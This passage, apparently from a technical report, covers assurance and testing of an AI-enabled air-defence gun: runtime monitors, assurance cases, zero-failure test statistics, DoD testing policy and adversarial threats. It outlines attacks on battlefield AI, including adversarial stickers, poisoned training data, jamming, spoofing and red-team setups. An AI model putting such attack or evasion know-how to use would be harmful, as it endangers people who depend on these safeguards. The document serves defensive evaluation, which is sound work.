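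DARPA did not disclose which aircraft won, so the flights are evidence about how to test AI safely but not about how well it fights. They also relied on safety pilots in the cockpit, and an uncrewed fighter such as the YFQ-44A would need software to do what those pilots did.

A monitor is harder to design for the gun because the gun has no safe state. If the X-62A's AI misbehaved, a pilot could level the wings and fly home, whereas if a monitor stops the gun from firing, the helicopter is safe but a drone may get through.

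A short program could serve as the monitor by calculating each target's length from its radar distance and its size in the camera image. It would block automatic fire at anything longer than two metres and leave those targets to the operator. A helicopter is many times that length, and most small drones are shorter. The conditions of use would then have to state that the gun does not fire automatically at large drones, which need another defence.

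The size check is valuable only if it works when the network fails. Suppose testers replay 10,000 helicopter tracks, the network labels 10 hostile, and the size check wrongly passes 100. If the errors were unrelated, the expected number of tracks that both got wrong would be 0.1. But haze could cause both kinds of error, and in the worst case the size check would pass all 10 tracks the network got wrong. Testers should therefore run the check on the network's actual mistakes, and in the conditions that produced them, instead of multiplying the two error rates.

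### Putting the evidence into an argument

With code analysis, a reviewer can tick off a task. Data tables, robustness tests and a monitor do not add up to anything so definite, and somebody has to explain why together they are enough. The usual form for that explanation is an assurance case, a structured argument with evidence for each step. Part of the gun's case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat the claim |
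|---|---|---|
| The test images represent the aircraft that use the base | The table of conditions and a list of visiting helicopter types | A new type arrives |
| The network rarely labels a helicopter hostile in these conditions | Results on images the developers never had, and robustness tests | The supplier retrains the network |
| The size check blocks fire when the label is wrong | Code analysis, and a replay of the network's mistakes | Haze spoils both the label and the measurement |

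People who write such cases tend to look for support and overlook objections, so a reviewer who finds the last column empty should fill it in before reading the rest.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out a three-phase process for building assurance cases. The team came from the Pentagon's AI office, the non-profit research company MITRE and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The main claim in each case is that the system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. In the first phase, developers describe the system, divide that claim into smaller ones and agree what evidence each needs and who will review it. In the second, they test and improve the system in rounds until the reviewers accept the case. In the third, they monitor the system in service,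 reassess it at regular intervals and after major changes, and treat retraining as a modification.

Developers can reuse the results of existing safety, security and legal reviews instead of running similar tests for several offices. Kapusta and colleagues also define harm more broadly than MIL-STD-882E does, to include damage to the mission. A drone that the network misses clearly belongs in a case built on their definition, whereas under MIL-STD-882E an engineer can argue that it is not a mishap.

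The framework specifies no acceptable error rate or level of risk and leaves the choice of methods to the developer, so two programmes could both follow it faithfully and deploy guns of very different quality. It therefore needs to be paired with an assurance level that sets how much evidence each claim must have. The team says that programmes will need more detail before they can apply the process.

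### Can an AI company's own evaluations count?

Suppliers of general-purpose models often provide their own evaluations. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) call such evaluations "a weak substitute" for military testing. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. They object that companies measure general abilities, while safety depends on the particular use. Aviation regulators approve a specific aircraft design against specific requirements, rather than vehicles in general. Similarly, a good score on puzzles is poor evidence that a model can identify targets.

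Khlaaf and Myers West make the same objection to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers from a model. The testers have no defined setting against which to judge the harm, and other researchers have repeatedly broken the safeguards that companies added as a result. Khlaaf and Myers West also accuse companies of choosing their own limits on risk, when a safety case should show that a system meets a limit set by society.

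Israeli forces reportedly used an algorithm that estimated how many civilians were in an area from phone mast signals, but did not account for phones that were switched off or children without phones. Such a program might count phones perfectly and still mislead the officer who relies on it. Only a test against the actual number of people present would reveal the error.

Defenders of company evaluations can reasonably reply that these were mostly built to find dangerous abilities, which a test of one military task would never look for. Established military methods are not sufficient either, since the Department of Defense concedes that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. The department itself recommends red-teaming to find failures that planned trials would miss. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that capability evaluations can be useful when engineers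 adapt them to proper safety analysis.

Company results are therefore good grounds for rejecting a model but not for accepting one. If a supplier's tests show that a model transcribes Arabic badly, an intelligence unit can rule it out for intercepted Arabic calls without repeating them. If the tests show that it transcribes studio recordings well, the unit still has to try it on noisy radio traffic in the right dialect. The same caution applies to claims that a model beats the average human. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a safety threshold because machines fail in different and less predictable ways. The Department warns that "as good as a human" is ambiguous, since people vary and it is unclear which human is meant.

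### Evidence for each index

No standard yet specifies what evidence a learned function needs at each criticality index. The table combines the methods above and has no official standing. The rows for indices 3, 2 and 1 each include everything required in the row above.

| Index | Proposed evidence for a learned function |
|---|---|
| 5 | A short record of why the function cannot affect safety |
| 4 | A written description of the permitted use, and tests of the most dangerous errors on realistic data |
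| 3 | Stated conditions of use; data requirements traced to safety requirements; data and model cards; a table of conditions with every gap explained; test data that the developers have never used |
| 2 | Robustness tests and searches for worst cases; checks on what drives the output; tests on the weapon's own computer; trials of every safeguard on the network's actual mistakes; an assurance case |
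| 1 | An outside review of the training data; mathematical proofs where the network is small enough; a conventional monitor for each catastrophic hazard, with the full index 1 code analysis |

At index 1 the monitor replaces the code analysis, which nobody can usefully do on the network. This departs from the standard, so the buyer has to approve it as a change to the task table. Without that approval, the code analysis counts as unfinished and the recorded contribution to risk is High. The risk should also stay High if no monitor is possible, because the strongest evidence in the table would be missing.

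The gun with all three modes has a labelling function at index 1. Suppose its maker has good results on unseen images, but the table of conditions has no images of helicopters seen from behind in rain at dusk. The maker can collect those images, or the conditions of use can forbid automatic fire in rain at dusk. The size check can serve as the monitor for helicopters, but it does not detect missed drones, so the maker also needs the separate alarm for fast objects flying towards the base. That alarm needs its own code analysis.

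A version with only mode A and full safeguards would be at index 2. The maker could then omit the outside review and the proofs, but would still have to test the safeguards on the network's mistakes. The size check would still need code analysis, because the program protects against a catastrophic hazard.

If the maker retrains the network every month, it has to retest the network each time and test the safeguards again on the new network's mistakes. Much of this testing consists of replaying stored images. The size check and the alarm have not changed, so their code analysis still holds as long as the new network sends them the same kind of information as the old one.

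## Working out how much testing a level requires

MIL-STD-882E requires in-depth testing of safety functions at software criticality indices 1, 2 and 3 but sets no number of trials. A programme can calculate one by choosing the highest failure rate it will accept, then working out how many trials in a row must succeed to make a worse rate implausible.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the gun's network labels a friendly helicopter hostile in a fraction *p* of encounters. The chance that it gets one encounter right is 1 − *p*, and if the encounters are independent, the chance that it gets *n* in a row right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, applied the same formula to flight control programs that process a stream of inputs.

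As *n* grows, this chance shrinks. Once it is below 5 per cent, a clean run would be surprising if the true rate were *p* or worse, and engineers say they have shown with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below *p*. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For small rates, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so *n* is roughly 3/*p*.

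| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials in a row | Time at 30 encounters a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 1 day |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 100 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 2.7 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 27 years |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | 273 years |

The same rule applies to rates per hour. One aircraft would have to fly for about 3 billion hours, or some 340,000 years, without a catastrophic failure to show that it meets the airliner rate of one such failure in a billion hours.

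"95 per cent confidence" means that a gun that fails at exactly the unacceptable rate would pass the test one time in 20. It does not mean a 95 per cent chance that the gun is good enough. If this is too lenient for an index 1 function, the programme can require 99 per cent confidence, which raises the total for a rate of 1 in 10,000 from 29,956 to about 46,000.

### Choosing a rate for the gun

Showing that a gun mislabels no more than one in 10,000 friendly encounters takes about 1,000 days at 30 encounters a day. The base has nearly 11,000 such encounters a year, so a gun that only just met this target would label a helicopter hostile about once a year and, in mode C, shoot at it. A commander who would accept one such shot in a century needs a rate of about 1 in 1.1 million, which would take 300 years to show at this base. Testers have to watch for about three times as long as the period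 the commander wants without a mistake.

If the network mislabels one helicopter during the test, testers need about 47,400 encounters in all, or 4.3 years, and with two failures they need about 63,000. They should decide before the test how many failures they will allow. If they plan for none and extend the test only when one occurs, a gun with a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 has about a 7.6 per cent chance of passing rather than 5 per cent.

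Guns that meet the requirement can also fail the clean-run test. A network three times better than the target, with one wrong label in 30,000, would fail nearly two times in three. It would need a rate of about 1 in 580,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of passing. A maker who expects to pass therefore has to far exceed the stated requirement or pay for a longer test that tolerates some failures.

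Missed drones have to be tested separately. Showing that the network misses fewer than 1 drone in 100 takes 299 drone flights without a miss, which is affordable with small drones. But both tests have to use the same firing threshold. If the maker raises the threshold after a false alarm involving a helicopter, the earlier drone flights no longer count.

### Why testing cannot reach very low rates

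One failure in a billion hours is a reasonable target. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 1 in 10 chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has several critical systems. But nobody can confirm by testing that a system meets the target. Butler and Finelli calculated the average wait for the first failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The wait is more than a million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

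Testing can take less time than operation if a system acts rarely and each test is quick. A flight control program handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing it takes as long as flying it. Butler and Finelli calculate that for a system that handles one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, the million years of testing fall to 1.3 years. They warn that few real-time systems are like this, and that checking whether each answer was right often takes longer than producing it. The gun's labelling function also handles inputs infrequently. At a tenth of a second each, a computer could replay 3 million encounters in three and a half days, but the maker doesn't have 3 million different, realistic encounters in which somebody knows what the aircraft was.

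Fixing faults does not overcome the limit, because the faults that remain are the ones that rarely show. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failures from the testing of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the testers had run the system for 22 times as long as they could claim it would run, on average, before the next failure. After 130 failures the ratio was 70, so each improvement required more testing than the last. A fix may also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out by testing requires another long run without failures.

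Littlewood and Strigini also express the limit as a forecast. An observer who knows only that a system has run for some time without failure should give it an even chance of running as long again without one. After 30,000 clean encounters, the base could therefore expect an even chance of another 1,000 days without a wrong label, and about a 27 per cent chance of at least one wrong label in the next year.

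The same obstacle arises in other fields. In RAND's *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety. Daniels and Tudor point out that the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, its most demanding level, while acknowledging that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. For a weapon, failure-free testing can reasonably support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000, or perhaps 1 in 10,000. A programme that needs a lower rate has to get the rest of its assurance from the design, for example from a monitor that engineers can analyse.

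### Getting more from fewer trials

Bayesian methods let a programme use evidence from before the test. Reviewers state their initial belief about the failure rate as a probability distribution and update it with each result. In the simplest version, the initial belief counts as a certain number of trials without a failure. If experience with a nearly identical network justified counting 20,000 such trials, the gun would need only about 10,000 more to reach the 1 in 10,000 target.

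Littlewood and Strigini know of no accepted measure of how similar two software products are, so nobody can calculate how much an earlier product's record should count towards a new one. A supplier's good record is also weaker evidence than it looks. If its last eight networks all met their targets, and reviewers know nothing else, the chance that the ninth will is only 90 per cent. Someone who wants to claim a million hours between failures after a thousand hours of testing must have almost believed the claim before testing began.

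*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts from the expert's doubt about their own estimate. Suppose an expert is 95 per cent sure that the gun's rate of wrong labels is below 1 in 10,000 and can say nothing about the other 5 per cent. In the worst case, the gun always gets the label wrong if the expert is mistaken, so the chance of a wrong label at the next encounter could be as high as about 1 in 20. A few trials without a wrong label would rule out that extreme, but the example shows why reviewers should ask how high the rate could be if the expert is mistaken.

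Rushby's calculation for aircraft software, which starts with a 99 per cent chance that the program contains no dangerous fault, does not transfer to a network. According to *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study for the US Air Force, deployed models are certain to meet conditions that were missing from their training data and to behave in unanticipated ways. Few reviewers could honestly start by believing that the gun's network will never mislabel anything.

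**Simulation.** A simulator can produce a million helicopter encounters overnight, including ones too dangerous to stage, but the results only measure how the network performs in the simulated world. If reviewers think there is a 1 in 20 chance that the simulator leaves out something that confuses the network, such as glare off wet rotor blades, then no number of simulated trials should make them more than 95 per cent sure of the result. To justify counting simulated trials as evidence, the programme can fly several hundred real encounters, recreate each one in the simulator and compare the network's scores. Simulated trials would then count only in the conditions where the real and simulated scores agreed. Where they disagreed, simulation could still reveal failures for testers to reproduce in flight.

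This is not enough for some weapons. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, notes that certain systems are too dangerous to test live and too difficult to simulate credibly. It proposes starting these systems on the least risky work under supervision, as junior doctors do, and recording what they would have done with more freedom. Twenty guns in mode A, each with 30 friendly encounters a day, could log what they would have done in mode C and collect 29,956 encounters in 50 days. Somebody would have to establish what each aircraft really was, perhaps from control tower records.

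Testing rare, hard cases separately can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose that 1 per cent of friendly encounters are hard ones, such as a helicopter in rain at dusk. A random sample of 29,956 encounters would include only about 300 of them. If the network made errors only in hard encounters, 299 error-free trials of those encounters would be enough to show that it meets the overall target, about a hundredth of the original number. This saving depends on the assumption that the network makes no mistakes in easy conditions, so the programme should test that too.

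It could allow each group half of the permitted errors. The network may then mislabel at most 1 in 200 hard encounters, which takes 598 trials without an error to show, and at most about 1 in 19,800 easy ones, which takes about 59,300. The total is larger than before, but easy encounters happen every day, and 20 bases could record enough of them in about 100 days. Only the 598 hard trials need staged flights. Each result holds with 95 per cent confidence, so both together hold with at least 90 per cent.

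Separate results are also easier to reuse. If the gun moves to a rainier base where 10 per cent of encounters are hard, testers can recalculate its overall rate, which could now be as high as 1 in 1,800. They could not do this with only a single figure from random sampling.

Near misses can support a lower estimated error rate than a clean run alone. Suppose the network's scores run from 0 to 100, the firing threshold is 90, and in 3,000 clean encounters 30 helicopters scored above 50 and 3 scored above 70. The count fell tenfold over 20 points. If it falls tenfold again over the next 20, the expected number above 90 is 0.3 in 3,000, or 1 in 10,000. The clean run alone supports only 1 in 1,000.

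The extra factor of ten depends on three helicopters and an assumption that the pattern continues. Littlewood and Strigini reject such assumptions of continuity for software, because software fails when particular combinations of events occur, not when some measurable stress gets too high. The same objection applies to networks. Near misses are more useful as a warning. A helicopter that scores 85 is a reason to investigate before anyone counts another trial as clean.

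### Rating each intervention

A person supervising a test prevents some failures by stepping in. Robert Joslin, a former Marine Corps test pilot who now teaches at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, proposed a way to record these prevented failures in Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025). His Pilot Intervention Rating Scale grades each intervention by the consequence it avoided. Within each grade, an intervention gets a lower number if the pilot followed an existing procedure and a higher one if the pilot improvised.

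| Rating | Condition | What the pilot's action avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 6 | Emergency | Major aircraft damage, serious injury or death |
| 3 or 4 | Abnormal | Minor damage or minor injury |
| 1 or 2 | Normal | Inconvenience, with no effect on safety |

Joslin designed the scale for developmental and operational test flights, and argued that no existing scale suited aircraft with AI. Evaluators also have to check whether each intervention was justified, since a pilot who interrupts a sound manoeuvre may reduce safety.

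In the talk *Pilot Intervention Rating Scale*, Joslin described later trying the scale on voluntary safety reports from pilots. A keyword search found 139 reports, many of which turned out to be irrelevant when he read them. He rated the rest from 1 to 5. One report, which he rated 5, described a pilot who had to take over because the guidance showed the aircraft on course when it was about to miss the runway. The trial shows that the scale can be applied to real events, but nobody had verified the reports, they did not come from flight tests, and none was about AI.

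For the gun, the matching event is an operator in mode B stopping it from firing at a helicopter. That would rate 5 or 6, and testers should count it as a failure of the labelling function even though nobody was hurt. Otherwise a skilled test operator could hide a poor network's failures. If the operator wrongly stops a shot at a real drone, that error counts against the operator.

The ratings only rank interventions, because the steps between them are not equal. Five ratings of 1 and one of 6 average less than 2, which would hide the one event that matters. Testers should report how many interventions fell into each grade instead of an average.

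A short record without interventions also proves little. Even if all 21 of the X-62A's flights had passed without an intervention, as its dogfights did, the zero-failure rule would show only that pilots needed to intervene on fewer than about 13 per cent of flights.

### What the arithmetic assumes

All these numbers assume that trials are independent. Suppose that each helicopter flight past the base gives the gun six tracks, from the same side in the same light. If the network gets one right, it will probably get all six right. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of tracks per flight and ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how alike they are. If the six tracks are effectively copies, ρ is 1, and 29,956 tracks count as only 4,993 independent trials, one per flight. The test then supports a failure rate of about 1 in 1,700,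 not 1 in 10,000. If the test produces no failures, ρ can't be estimated from it, so it is more cautious to count flights than tracks.

The test conditions also have to match the conditions of use because, according to Littlewood and Strigini, nobody knows how to convert a result from one environment into a prediction for another. A test without failures at one base is therefore weak evidence that the system will work at a different base, and even weaker evidence that it will work where an enemy chooses the conditions.

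Finally, the calculation assumes that neither the system nor its pattern of use changes. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, named this condition in a mailing-list discussion of Kalra and Paddock's work, while defending their reasoning as straightforward. Retraining the network violates this condition, and adding a new camera can too. Butler and Finelli explain that if the failure rate changes over time, testers would have to estimate it separately for each moment of interest.

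Repeated attempts make it more likely that an inadequate version passes by chance, an error that is easy to miss. If the maker submits five versions that are each exactly as bad as the limit, and testers give each a fresh test at 95 per cent confidence, there is a 23 per cent chance that at least one will pass. Reviewers should ask how many earlier versions failed.

### What the Pentagon requires of operational testers

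The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It took effect on 9 December 2024. It is a formal issuance, unlike the memo that contains the tenets for responsible AI.

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, as the gun's network does. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, until methods mature, and it also excludes generative AI. It therefore has no equivalent procedure for the language models that staff use to draft reports or rank targets.

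Under the manual, testers must hold their own test data, which shares no examples with the developers' data and which the developers never see. The test data must represent real operations, include unfamiliar and erroneous inputs, and should grow over time. Programme managers must give testers access to the training data and technical details of the model, and testers help write that access into contracts.

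The test strategy must cover the following:

- how the model and the people who use it perform together
- simulation of "infrequent and dangerous conditions", along with a plan for validating the simulator
- monitoring after fielding, including which changes to the design or surroundings may require more tests

Testers also have to support ways to detect when incoming data drift from the training data, and to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

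The amount of testing depends on a risk-based assessment, but the Department of Defense does not specify a number of trials, a confidence level or how to weigh simulated trials against live ones. One programme could follow the manual with 300 independent helicopter encounters and another with 30,000. The gun's programme should therefore write its own rate, confidence level, number of permitted failures and definition of an encounter into the test strategy before the first trial.

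The manual does not seem to have been cancelled. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, which has entries up to 10 July 2026, still lists it under its original date with no recorded change, and an instruction the department issued that month relies on two of its companion manuals. However, a programme may be able to avoid some of the manual's requirements. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that a board created under the January 2026 AI strategy can waive testing requirements that are not in statute. Much of the detail in the manual, such as the withheld test data, is department policy, so a reviewer should ask whether the programme has a waiver and what it covers.

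## Testing against an enemy who adapts

A long run of trials without failure shows that a weapon rarely fails by chance, but an enemy will look for ways to make it fail. Anyone who finds a disguise or false signal that the weapon's neural network mislabels can use it repeatedly, and against every other weapon with the same network.

Suppose the network gives a wrong label in one normal encounter out of 10,000, but in 30 per cent of the encounters that the enemy has shaped. If the enemy shapes one encounter in ten, the overall rate is:

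0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03009

This is about 3 per cent, some 300 times the normal error rate. At 30 encounters a day, the base would go from about one wrong label a year to nearly one a day. Almost all of these errors come from the shaped encounters, so a network ten times more accurate in normal conditions would still be wrong about 3 per cent of the time. The enemy could double the normal error rate by shaping only one encounter in 3,000.

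The share of one in ten would not stay fixed either. If the trick works, the enemy will use it more often, and the rate will climb towards 30 per cent. For missed drones, the rate could start at 30 per cent, because the enemy decides how every hostile drone looks and flies. The enemy has less control over friendly helicopters, and would have to disturb the gun's sensors or the helicopters' identification signals to make the gun fire at one.

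### Why a severity-based level assumes accidents

A shot-down helicopter is equally severe whether a fault or an enemy caused the shot, so the severity category doesn't reflect how hard someone might try to cause it. The control category, however, rests on an unstated assumption about likelihood. A function qualifies for category 3 because several independent safeguards would have to fail together, which seldom happens by accident, but an enemy can try to cause it. For example, the gun's size check depends on the radar's distance measurement, and the network's tracks come partly from the same radar, so interference with the radar could cause errors in both.

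Jens Braband, a Siemens engineer, notes in *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (2017) that targeted attacks do not occur at random and that a newly discovered weakness can change the risk immediately. Past failure rates are therefore a poor guide to future attacks.

Some safety measures work only against accidents. *Converging Safety and Security* (Beuster, Doebbert and Scholl, 2026) explains that industrial safety protocols traditionally attach a short calculated code to each message so that the receiver can detect transmission errors. If static corrupts the message, the code no longer matches. But anyone who forges a message can also calculate a matching code, unless the calculation requires a secret key. An engineer thinking only of accidents could conclude that such a code makes it safe to load new networks onto the gun, and give the loading software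 a mild grade. An enemy who took over that software could replace the network.

Civil aviation dealt with the gap by adding a separate security process. Airliner software developers still follow DO-178C, which does not cover security, according to Blecken, Hintze and God (2024), in *Enabling Airworthiness Security by a Holistic Security Engineering Process*. European regulators at first set special security conditions for individual aircraft types, such as the Airbus A380, and in 2020 made security part of the certification rules for large aeroplanes.

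### How an enemy can interfere

| Class | What the enemy affects | Possible effect on the gun |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and camouflage | How objects look or move | The network takes a drone for a harmless aircraft, or the gun wastes ammunition on decoys |
| Jamming and spoofed signals | Radar, radio and identification signals | Tracks disappear, or carry a false position or identity |
| Manipulated inputs | The data that reach the network | The network gives a wrong label to something a person would recognise |
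| Corrupted training data | The examples from which the network learns | Every copy of the network has the same hidden weakness |
| Tampering and capture | The gun, its software or its supply chain | Somebody alters the gun, or studies a captured one until they find its weaknesses |

Only some attacks on a military AI system involve the model directly. Nathaniel Bastian, an Army officer who manages DARPA's work on attacks against battlefield AI, told SIGNAL Media that people have concentrated too much on the model. In *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he lists the system's surroundings, sensors, data links and development process as further points of attack.

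The choice of tests depends most on whether the enemy could capture the gun. An enemy with a captured gun can try thousands of inputs in private and use only the best, while one who meets it only in battle gets a few attempts and may never learn why one succeeded. Since armies lose equipment, testers of a gun that will serve near the front should assume that the enemy has one.

### Evidence from tests and from Ukraine

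The best-known physical test was a civilian one. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues report that stickers on a real stop sign made an image classifier misread it in 84.8 per cent of video frames filmed from a moving car. They knew the classifier's internal workings. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) notes that researchers have mostly demonstrated such attacks in the laboratory, with complete control of the data and access to the model.

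The danger to weapons could therefore be smaller or larger than academic research suggests. Dust, distance and movement might spoil a trick that works on a road sign, and an enemy who deceives a camera may still have to deceive a radar. But an enemy can also combine methods that academic researchers usually study one at a time. DARPA states on the page for *SABER*, its programme on the subject, that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown".

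DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is meant to build a team that attacks complete military systems in realistic settings. An earlier DARPA programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, paid for defences and shared testing tools. Bastian (2025), in a document with the same name as the SABER programme, describes two nine-month exercises. In one, the team tries to slow an uncrewed ground vehicle that finds its own way over rough terrain. In the other, it tries to make an autonomous drone fail its mission. Each exercise has four experiments, and the team is supposed to improve its score by 40 per cent between the first and the last. Proposals were due in May 2025 and the programme lasts two years, so it should run until at least mid-2027. DARPA does not seem to have published any results.

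War has provided clearer evidence that an enemy adapts quickly, although the best figures concern a weapon without a neural network. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told a congressional subcommittee in March 2024 that Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, was about 70 per cent effective when Ukraine first used it and about 6 per cent effective six weeks later, after Russian forces had adjusted their jamming. The shell had not changed, but its earlier test results were accurate only for conditions that no longer existed.

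Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Defined Defence*, draw a similar lesson from Ukraine, where they think revising software quickly can affect battlefield results within months. They argue that validating a model under normal conditions is no evidence of how it will perform against an adversary. They propose an open robustness benchmark for 2027 at the earliest, so a buyer cannot yet compare two suppliers' networks on the same adversarial test.

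### Grading the attacker

Security engineers grade protection by the attacker it should withstand. IEC 62443, the main series of security standards for industrial control systems, has four security levels. The definitions of levels 2 to 4 below follow *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016), and the examples are invented.

| Security level | Protection against | Example for the gun |
|---|---|---|
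| 1 | Casual or accidental violations | A technician connects the wrong device |
| 2 | Deliberate attack by simple means, with few resources, general skills and low motivation | A trespasser tries obvious passwords |
| 3 | Sophisticated means, moderate resources, skills specific to such systems and moderate motivation | A criminal group is paid to disable the gun |
| 4 | Sophisticated means, extended resources, skills specific to such systems and high motivation | An enemy state's technical services study the gun |

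Level 4 is the most demanding, the reverse of the American index. *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (2026) associates level 4 with states that can find and exploit flaws nobody else has discovered. A weapon's security level can rise even if the weapon doesn't change, because a gun that faces only trespassers in peacetime may face a state a week later.

A system can have a different level for each of seven groups of requirements, which include controlling who may use it, protecting it from modification, keeping data confidential and keeping the system available. IEC gives the example (3,3,3,1,2,1,3), in which confidentiality has only level 1. Braband proposes level 1 for both confidentiality and availability in railway signalling, because they have little effect on safety there. Level 1 would be too low for the gun, because a drone gets through if the enemy blocks the gun, and an enemy who steals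 the network can search it for weaknesses at leisure. The gun probably needs level 4 in all seven groups.

Aviation's equivalent is DO-326A, which EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020) accepts as a way to show compliance. An applicant identifies the parts worth protecting and how an attacker could reach them, works out the effect on safety, and judges the risk from the severity of that effect and the difficulty of the attack. Under a companion document, ED-203A, each protective measure gets a security assurance level, which determines how much evidence the developer needs for it. This level is separate from the software level. Reviewers should check which edition applies, because the software testing vendor LDRA already refers to DO-326B.

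In *Cyber Security*, Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority (DASA) recommends the DO-326A process for crewed military aircraft but does not yet require it. DASA could not find out how the US Air Force and Army protected their aircraft from such attacks when it tried in about 2021, so it does not accept their certification as proof of protection. A buyer of the gun could have the same problem with an ally's approval.

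DO-326A covers "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction", and IEC 62443 covers violations of a control system's security. Neither covers an enemy who paints a drone to look like something else, because that involves no electronic interaction with the gun and no break-in. A gun could therefore meet the highest security level and still be easy to deceive.

### Combining the attacker's grade with severity

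The simplest method is to convert both grades to a common scale and take the higher. An Italian Ministry of Defence (2020) airworthiness document includes an example table of equivalence between security and design levels. But Braband finds no simple match between security levels and the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508. Taking the higher grade also adds little for weapons, because almost every function that helps to fire one is already at index 1 or 2. The extra work would be more analysis of the gun's code, which would not help against painted drones. The rule is useful mainly for supporting software with a less demanding safety grade, such as the program that loads new networks.

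A variant is to use a single scale from the start. *AI-DAL* (Cox, 2024) proposes setting security requirements for AI from the severity of failure alone, as aviation does for software. Cox argues that attacks, defences and uses are too varied for regulators to handle without one readable scale. This is easy to administer, but a function that can kill would need the same protection whether its likely attacker was a vandal or an army. A draft European standard for machinery, prEN 50742, instead combines the possible harm, the attacker's ability and the system's exposure in one scale from 0 to 4. Beuster and colleagues describe level 2 as protection against moderately capable attackers and level 4 as protection for very exposed systems with a critical effect on safety.

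Combining the grades by arithmetic is risky. An early draft of one part of IEC 62443, which was voted down, multiplied a likelihood from 1 to 5 by an impact from 1 to 5, then converted the product into a security level. Braband explains that this was unsound because the numbers only rank the categories, so multiplying them is meaningless. An unlikely attack with major impact scored 8 and received level 1, the protection suitable for accidents, while a possible attack with moderate impact scored 9 and received level 2.

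The second method rates the attacker separately from severity. Under a German railway guideline of 2015, which Braband describes, assessors score the attacker's resources and know-how from 2 to 4 and use a table to convert the two scores into a level. The level drops by one if the attacker must be on site, if investigators could trace the attack, or if the attack could do only limited harm. A state attacking the gun scores 4 on both, which gives level 4. None of the reductions applies, because a hostile drone comes from outside the base, an army at war does not fear being traced, and the attack could kill.

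In the third method, the programme combines safety and security in one assurance case and asks how an enemy could defeat each claim. This would reveal that the network and the size check share a radar, and it covers deception as well as hacking. But the method does not specify how much work is required, so a programme short of time can write a brief and confident case.

The best arrangement for the gun is to use the second method to decide how much hostile testing it needs and the third to record the results. Braband would keep safety and security approvals as separate as possible, which suits railways, where the two kinds of evidence change at different speeds. For a weapon, separate approvals could leave nobody responsible for deception. DoD's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) states that the officials who authorise a system's cybersecurity are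 not responsible for how well its model performs. If the safety engineers also consider only accidents, no one has to check whether a disguised drone will get past the network.

### What changes in testing

A red team imitates an enemy's attacks so that the defenders can find and fix weaknesses. The attacker's grade can determine what the team receives. The table below is an unofficial proposal.

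| Attacker's grade | What the red team works with |
|---|---|
| 1 | No red team; ordinary testers include mistakes and misuse |
| 2 | Public information and equipment that anyone can buy |
| 3 | The manuals, a working gun to practise on, and specialists in sensors and machine learning |
| 4 | All of this, plus a copy of the network, samples of its training data and a description of every safeguard |

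SABER should help show how much each of these is worth, because its red team will receive differing amounts of information, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). If a team with only public information does nearly as well as one that has the network, keeping the network secret is a weak defence.

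Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, criticise current teams for looking mainly for flaws in models and neglecting how models, users and surroundings interact. The team testing the gun should be free to target its operators too, for instance by causing so many false alarms that they stop checking. Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, recommend that AI teams adopt the formal rules of engagement that cybersecurity teams use. They also warn that developers often cannot patch flaws in AI. Unlike correcting a faulty line of code, retraining the gun's network on one disguise may leave it open to a similar one. The programme then has to add a safeguard or narrow the conditions of use.

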